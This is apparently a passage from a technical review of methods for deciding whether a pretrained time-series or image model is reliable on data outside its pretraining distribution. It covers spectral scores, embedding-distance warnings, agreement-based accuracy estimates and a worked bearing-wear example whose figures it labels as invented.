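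The time scale may matter here too. *Application of PDE emulators for a multi-material, multi-physics simulation problem* (2026) describes fine-tuning a fluid model called SPUS on 38 of the shock simulations. SPUS had learned to predict one time step ahead, and fine-tuning it the same way gave large errors even early in the sequence. The researchers therefore trained it to jump ahead by any number of steps from 1 to 100. This adds variety along the axis where the models in the grid experiment did worst, but it also lets the model predict a late frame without building on errors in its earlier predictions. To separate the two effects, the researchers could train one copy on jumps of many lengths and another only on the jump used in the test, then compare both on a length that neither had seen.

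## Deciding whether to trust a model outside its pretraining data

A company that wants to use a published model can rarely afford to pretrain a second copy on other data, as the crossed design requires. But it can compare its own data with the pretraining data, look for warning signs in the model's representations, or collect labels and measure the error. The checks that need no labels are cheaper, but a model can pass all of them and still perform poorly on the company's data.

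### Comparing new data with the pretraining data

To find out whether a model has seen signals like the new ones, a researcher can compare dominant frequencies:

1. Cut both datasets into windows of the length the model reads, with the same padding and rescaling.
2. Remove slow trends, for instance by replacing each measurement with its change since the previous one.
3. Find each window's dominant frequency with the Fourier transform.
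4. For each new window, work out what share of the pretraining windows have a dominant frequency within, say, one cycle of it.

The second step matters because a drift across the whole window often has more power than the rhythm of interest. In a 512-step window, taking differences between consecutive values multiplies the power at $k$ cycles by $4\sin^2(\pi k/512)$, which strengthens a 20-cycle rhythm about 400-fold relative to a one-cycle drift. Differencing strengthens fast noise even more, so it's worth checking whether the result holds without it.

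The comparison requires the pretraining data, or at least their spectrum. Several developers describe their corpora only in summary, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not even tabulate training cutoff dates for the six pretrained models they tested. A developer could help by publishing a histogram of the dominant frequencies in its corpus, without releasing any of the data.

Even complete overlap doesn't show that the model represents such signals well. In the tests of MOMENT-small, the heads explained only about a third of the labels' variance in three of the seen bands. The comparison also ignores labels, so it can't detect a relation shift.

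### Spectral predictability

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator for Time Series Forecasting*, propose a score that needs only the new data. (They are a different group from the one that tested MOMENT-small.) Let $p_k$ be the share of a signal's power at frequency $k$, and $K$ the number of frequencies, which is 256 for a 512-step window. The score is one minus the normalised entropy of the spectrum:

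$$\Omega=1-\frac{H}{\log K},\qquad H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k.$$

A sine wave with a whole number of cycles has all its power at one frequency, so $H=0$ and $\Omega=1$. In practice the score is lower, because Wang, Yang and colleagues first fade out both ends of the series to reduce spectral leakage. This leaves two-thirds of the wave's power at its true frequency and moves a sixth to each neighbour. The entropy is then 0.87, so $\Omega = 1 - 0.87/\log 256 = 0.84$. White noise typically scores about 0.08 rather than 0, because its power is equal across frequencies only on average, and any single window is uneven by chance.

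$\Omega$ can't detect a spectral shift because it depends only on how concentrated the power is, regardless of frequency. A 5-cycle wave and a 50-cycle wave therefore have the same score, even if the model has seen only one of them. TimesFM forecast a 24-step cycle much better than a 25-step one, although their scores are almost identical.

The score may still show how well any model can do on a dataset. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared the scores of 28 datasets from GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark, with the published errors of 51 models. Errors were lower on datasets with higher scores. Above 0.5, foundation models used zero-shot had errors up to 60% lower than those of statistical methods and ordinary deep-learning models. Below 0.4 they had no clear advantage, and below 0.2 all types of model did about equally badly. They recommend trying zero-shot models first above 0.5 and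 models that need less compute below 0.4.

The evidence for this rule is weaker than the thresholds suggest. The correlation between the score and the foundation models' advantage had a magnitude of 0.56 against deep-learning models but only 0.23 against statistical methods, and with 28 datasets the weaker correlation could easily be chance. On one dataset with a score of 0.66, the statistical methods outperformed the foundation models by nearly 50%. The pattern was also absent in a second group of foundation models, which had to be pretrained again on a different corpus because their original corpora overlapped with the benchmark. Wang, Yang and colleagues suspect that the change of corpus was responsible, but the two groups also contain different models, which could explain the difference.

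The pattern was reversed in their own controlled experiments, which compared DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, with a network built around a frozen language model. DLinear's relative advantage grew with the score in three of the four data sources. This doesn't contradict the benchmark results, because the language model had not been pretrained on time series. But it does show that a high score isn't a reason to choose just any large pretrained network.

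Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked for a link between spectral entropy and the advantage of pretrained models, and found none in their seven groups of series. The median normalised entropy was nearly the same for weekly Wikipedia page views (0.92), where pretrained models gained most, and exchange rates (0.93), where they gained nothing. Moghadasi and Ghaderi computed entropy on the changes between measurements, so the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 don't apply to these values.

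Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *The Spectrum Is Not Enough*, proved that part of this problem affects every score based on the power spectrum. Their argument compares a series with a scrambled copy:

1. Take the Fourier transform of a series, keep the size of every component, give each one a random phase, and transform back. The copy has the same power at every frequency, so $\Omega$ doesn't change.
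2. The error of the best linear forecast depends only on the spectrum, so it doesn't change either.
3. If many frequencies share the power, the copy is close to a Gaussian process, for which no forecast can beat the best linear one.
4. A model may therefore beat the best linear forecast on the original by a wide margin and have no such advantage on the copy, although both have the same score.

A series in which the same burst recurs at irregular intervals is an example. A model can recognise the start of a burst and predict the rest, but scrambling the phases smears the bursts across the whole series. If $\sigma^2_{\text{lin}}$ is the error of the best linear forecast and $\sigma^2_*$ the lowest error that any forecast could reach from the same information, the relative gain of a forecast $h$ over the linear one satisfies

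$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{lin}}-\text{MSE}(h)}{\sigma^2_{\text{lin}}}\le\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{lin}}-\sigma^2_*}{\sigma^2_{\text{lin}}}.$$

The right-hand side is zero for a Gaussian process, and the spectrum alone doesn't determine it for other series.

Cakiroglu and colleagues then tested Chronos-Bolt on eight series from each of several datasets. With 512 steps of electricity data, its median error was 9.0% lower than that of a linear forecaster given the same 512 steps. On scrambled copies of the series, its median error was 8.8% higher than the linear forecaster's. However, the model's total gain over a linear forecaster given only 12 steps was 77% on the original series and 66% on the copies. Most of the benefit therefore came from structure that the spectrum reflects, so a spectral score could still help in choosing a model.

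$\Omega$ did badly even at predicting whether a longer history would help a linear forecaster, a question that depends only on the spectrum. When Cakiroglu and colleagues tested several scores on this question, $\Omega$ was right 24% of the time and a different spectral score was right 79% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

$\Omega$ is no better as a guide to choosing pretraining data. In *Is Spectral Predictability Enough?*, Hao, Seña and De Jesus (2026) pretrained three small forecasting networks on either noisy sine waves or simulations of chaotic systems with matching $\Omega$ scores, then fine-tuned them on ETTm1, the 15-minute transformer readings. Pretraining on the sine waves reduced the error by 2.3% on average, and pretraining on the chaotic series increased it by 13.2%. The two sources had effects in the same direction in only 53% of 168 configurations, and the correlation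 between their effects was −0.02.

Hao and colleagues matched the two sources only on the score, so the sources could still differ in their dominant frequencies, and some of the disagreement may come from an ordinary spectral shift. They tested a single real dataset and recommend using $\Omega$ only to rule out gross mismatches. In deployment, the safest use of $\Omega$ is to identify series so close to noise that no model is likely to forecast them well.

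### Distance in representation space

Another approach is to check whether the encoder gives new inputs unusual representations. Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, combine this with two other warnings to decide when a model for satellite images should withhold its answer. They started from an encoder pretrained on images from 250,000 locations, and trained networks on top of it to map burn scars, floods and landslides. The system uses three signals:

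- The input signal compares a scene's elevation, land cover and similar features with those of the pretraining locations. It also measures how many of those locations are nearby.
- The embedding signal is based on 64 clusters of pretraining representations. It measures how far a new image is from the nearest cluster, and how much closer it is to that cluster than to the others.
- The task signal comes from several prediction networks trained on the same task. It is high if each network is unsure or if they disagree.

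A small decision tree, trained on labelled examples, uses these signals to accept or reject each prediction. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues count a prediction as a failure if its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed areas and false alarms, is below 0.6 (0.5 for landslides). The table gives the failure rate among the half of the test images whose predictions each method ranks as most reliable.

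| Warning signal | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all images) | 33% | 21% | 53% |
| Distance to the nearest cluster | 24% | 21% | 56% |
| Closeness to one cluster over the others | 18% | 23% | 53% |
| Disagreement between networks | 14% | 11% | 41% |
| SHRUG-FM (combined signals) | 9% | 11% | 43% |

The embedding signals helped with burn scars but not with floods or landslides. Disagreement between the networks helped in all three tasks, and at this level of acceptance the full system beat it only on burn scars. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues report a more consistent advantage for the full system when they average over every possible share of accepted images. The landslide test set has only 68 images, so the difference between 41% and 43% is less than one image.

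It is uncertain even whether high or low values of the embedding signal predict failure. In the 2025 results, the model was more likely to fail on images that were not clearly closer to one cluster than to the others. The earlier workshop version of *SHRUG-FM*, by Cohrs, Osika and colleagues, had found the opposite for burn-scar maps, which were worse when images were more clearly closer to one cluster. The two versions used different numbers of clusters and scaled the distances differently. Anyone using such a signal therefore needs labelled failures to learn which values predict failure.

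The task signal can also miss failures. Cohrs and colleagues averaged the disagreement over the area the networks marked as burnt, so the signal missed a set of bad maps on which the networks marked nothing. The later version partly addresses this by also including pixels with a low predicted probability.

A more basic problem is that the embedding and task signals can both fail on the inputs the encoder handles worst, because it maps them close to familiar ones. The encoder in the earlier example counts cycles up to 30 and gives the same output for anything faster. A 50-cycle wave therefore gets the same representation as a 30-cycle wave, and its distance from the familiar data is zero. The prediction networks won't disagree more than usual either, because they all receive that familiar representation.

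Only a check computed outside the encoder can detect this, such as SHRUG-FM's comparison of land features or a comparison of spectra. SHRUG-FM expresses each land feature as a percentile of the pretraining data, which identifies extreme values but not values that fall in a gap. If a corpus had equal numbers of signals at 2 to 20 cycles and at 40 to 60, a 30-cycle signal would be at the 50th percentile, although the corpus contains nothing like it. Such checks also require information about the pretraining data, and Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues suggest that developers publish feature quantiles and cluster centres with their models.

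### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If unlabelled examples of the new data are available, comparing the predictions of several models can sometimes show how accurate each one is. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied hundreds of image classifiers on more than 20 shifts. They measured how often each pair of classifiers gave the same answer on the old data and on the new data. On many shifts, these two rates fell close to a straight line when plotted against each other after a standard transformation. When they did, the classifiers' accuracies on old and new data, plotted the same way, fell close to almost the same line.

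Researchers can find the agreement line without labels for the new data, and use it to estimate accuracy there:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}})+b,$$

where $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are a network's accuracies, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ and $b$ come from the agreement line. For photographs with artificial fog, Baek and colleagues found $a=0.870$ and $b=-0.239$. A network that is right 90% of the time on clear photographs should then be right about 81% of the time in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%.

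On shifts where both lines fit well, the average error of these estimates was at most 2 percentage points. The method did worse on Camelyon17, the tissue scans from a new hospital. There the agreement line explained only 23% of the variation, and the accuracy line only 26%. A poorly fitting agreement line can serve as a warning, because checking the fit requires no labels.

Agreement can't reveal a relation shift. It depends only on the inputs and the models, so if the correct labels change while the inputs stay the same, agreement doesn't change, however far accuracy falls. The method also compares discrete answers, so it doesn't apply directly to forecasts.

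Pretrained models add a difficulty because classifiers built on the same encoder may make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) finds that the method can still work if the classifiers differ enough, and that giving each linear head different random starting weights is crucial. Baek and colleagues had seen matching lines only for neural networks, but the later paper also finds them for linear models trained on CLIP's representations. But varying the head can't restore information that the encoder has lost. If the encoder gives 30-cycle and 50-cycle waves the same representation, different heads will agree on the fast waves about as often as on the slow ones, and the estimate will be too high.

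### Testing on recent data and against smaller models

The most reliable check is to measure the error on labelled data from the intended use. This is easier for forecasts because the true values become known as time passes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compare six pretrained models with four classical methods and three models trained on each dataset, testing them all on observations from 2026. The table gives the lowest average error for each type of method, relative to that of a simple forecast that repeats earlier values.

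| Data | Classical | Trained on the dataset | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

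Moghadasi and Ghaderi count five wins for pretrained models, one loss and one tie. The loss was on electricity, to the classical method Theta, although the leading pretrained models were statistically indistinguishable from it. On exchange rates, none of the 13 methods, including simple repetition, differed detectably from the others.

The pretrained models' advantage also depends on the baseline. On air quality, the best pretrained model's error was 13% below that of the best classical method but only 1% below that of N-BEATS, a neural network trained on the dataset. The comparison slightly favours the pretrained models, because the best one was chosen from six, while the best model trained on the dataset was chosen from only three. Still, no model trained on the dataset had a lower average error than the best pretrained model in any group.

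The models' stated uncertainty was less reliable than their forecasts. An 80% interval should contain the true value 80% of the time. Averaged over the seven groups, every pretrained model's intervals contained it less often than that, and Moirai 2's did so only 71% of the time. The intervals from Theta, a classical method, contained it 89% of the time. This difference between pretrained and classical methods had exceptions, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe it as consistent across all domains. TimesFM's intervals covered 82% of outcomes on daily Wikipedia data, and those of AutoARIMA, another classical method, covered only 72% on weather data. A company that sets its reserves by these intervals should check their coverage on its own data.

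Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, are more sceptical about pretrained models and argue that zero-shot performance is tied to the domains in the pretraining data. When forecasting 128 steps of synthetic signals, TimesFM had average errors of 0.13 and 0.15 on two datasets of waves whose frequencies were multiples of one another, and 1.13 and 0.89 on two datasets of waves with unrelated frequencies. But irregular mixtures are harder for any model to forecast, and the study had no reference model to show how much harder, so the larger errors may not be due to unfamiliarity.

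In a test on two years of daily electricity use in a single home, TimesFM, which has more than 500 million weights, had an average error of 4.49 after fine-tuning. SAMFormer, a network trained from scratch with only about 49,500 weights, had a lower error of 4.28. This shows that a small dedicated model is worth trying even when a large one is available.

It is weaker evidence against foundation models in general. A third model, TiRex, had a zero-shot error of 3.78 with the same history and forecast lengths, so it apparently beat both if the test periods were the same. The data are also very limited, because each test needs 128 days of history and 128 days to forecast, and two years contain fewer than three such periods without overlap. Karaouli and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.05 for SAMFormer, but this only reflects its random starting weights, not how much the result would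 change with another home or year.

Recent data can also be of a kind the model was trained on, as Wikipedia data is for TimesFM. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore call for benchmarks that hold out whole domains, chosen using what each model's developers disclose about its training data. Such benchmarks should also report which frequency bands are missing from the training data, since data from a new domain can still fall in a band that the training data covers.

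### A worked decision

Suppose a company uses a pretrained encoder and a trained head to detect worn bearings from their vibrations. It wants to use them in a new factory where the machines run faster, and it requires 90% accuracy. The figures in this example are invented.

The company first compares frequencies. Most vibrations in the new factory have 40 to 60 cycles per window, while few signals in the encoder's published corpus have more than 30. The vibrations' spectral predictability is high, but this is not reassuring because fast waves can score as high as slow ones. The new representations are also close to familiar ones, but that may be because the encoder is mapping fast waves onto familiar slow ones.

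The company therefore pays inspectors to label 600 windows, half of them from worn bearings. It uses 400 for training and 200 for testing, and puts all the windows from any one machine on the same side of the split, so that no model can score well by recognising individual machines. It then compares five options, including a new head on the frozen encoder:

| Model | Accuracy in the new factory |
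|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder, existing head | 61% |
| Pretrained encoder, new head | 74% |
| Untrained encoder, new head | 72% |
| Pretrained model after full fine-tuning | 86% |
| Small network trained from scratch | 92% |

The new head does better than the old one, but hardly better than a head on an untrained encoder, so pretraining added little that a head can use on these signals. The small network's success shows that the labels are good enough and the task is possible. It is the best choice here, but its 92% accuracy was measured on 200 windows and has a standard error of about 2 points, so its true accuracy could be below 90%.

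The company can deal with this by letting the model abstain. Before the test, the company trained five copies of the small network from different random starts and decided to accept only unanimous answers. The copies agree on 160 of the test windows and are right on 155 of those (97%). On the other 40, the small network is right only 29 times. The company sends the bearings without a unanimous answer to an inspector. Disagreement among these copies is more informative than disagreement among heads on a shared encoder, because each copy learned its own features from fast signals.

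Other results would have justified other choices:

| Result | Choice |
|---|---|
| The existing head is clearly above 90% | Use the model as it is |
| The existing head fails, but a new head on the frozen encoder is clearly above 90% | Train a new head |
| Only the fine-tuned model is clearly above 90% | Fine-tune, and test again on the old factory if the same model has to work there |
| No model passes, but adding fast signals to the pretraining data of a small trial model clearly improves a new head | Pretrain on more data |
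| No model passes, even on the windows where its copies agree | Leave every decision to inspectors |

More pretraining is the most expensive choice and needs the strongest evidence. The company should first check in the trial that the added signals don't increase the error on slow signals. It would also need many unlabelled recordings of fast machines. If it has only a few, labelling them is probably a better use of its money.

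The test covers only the speeds at which the machines ran during data collection. The company should therefore measure the dominant frequency of each new window and send any bearing whose frequency falls outside the tested range to an inspector, even if all five copies agree.
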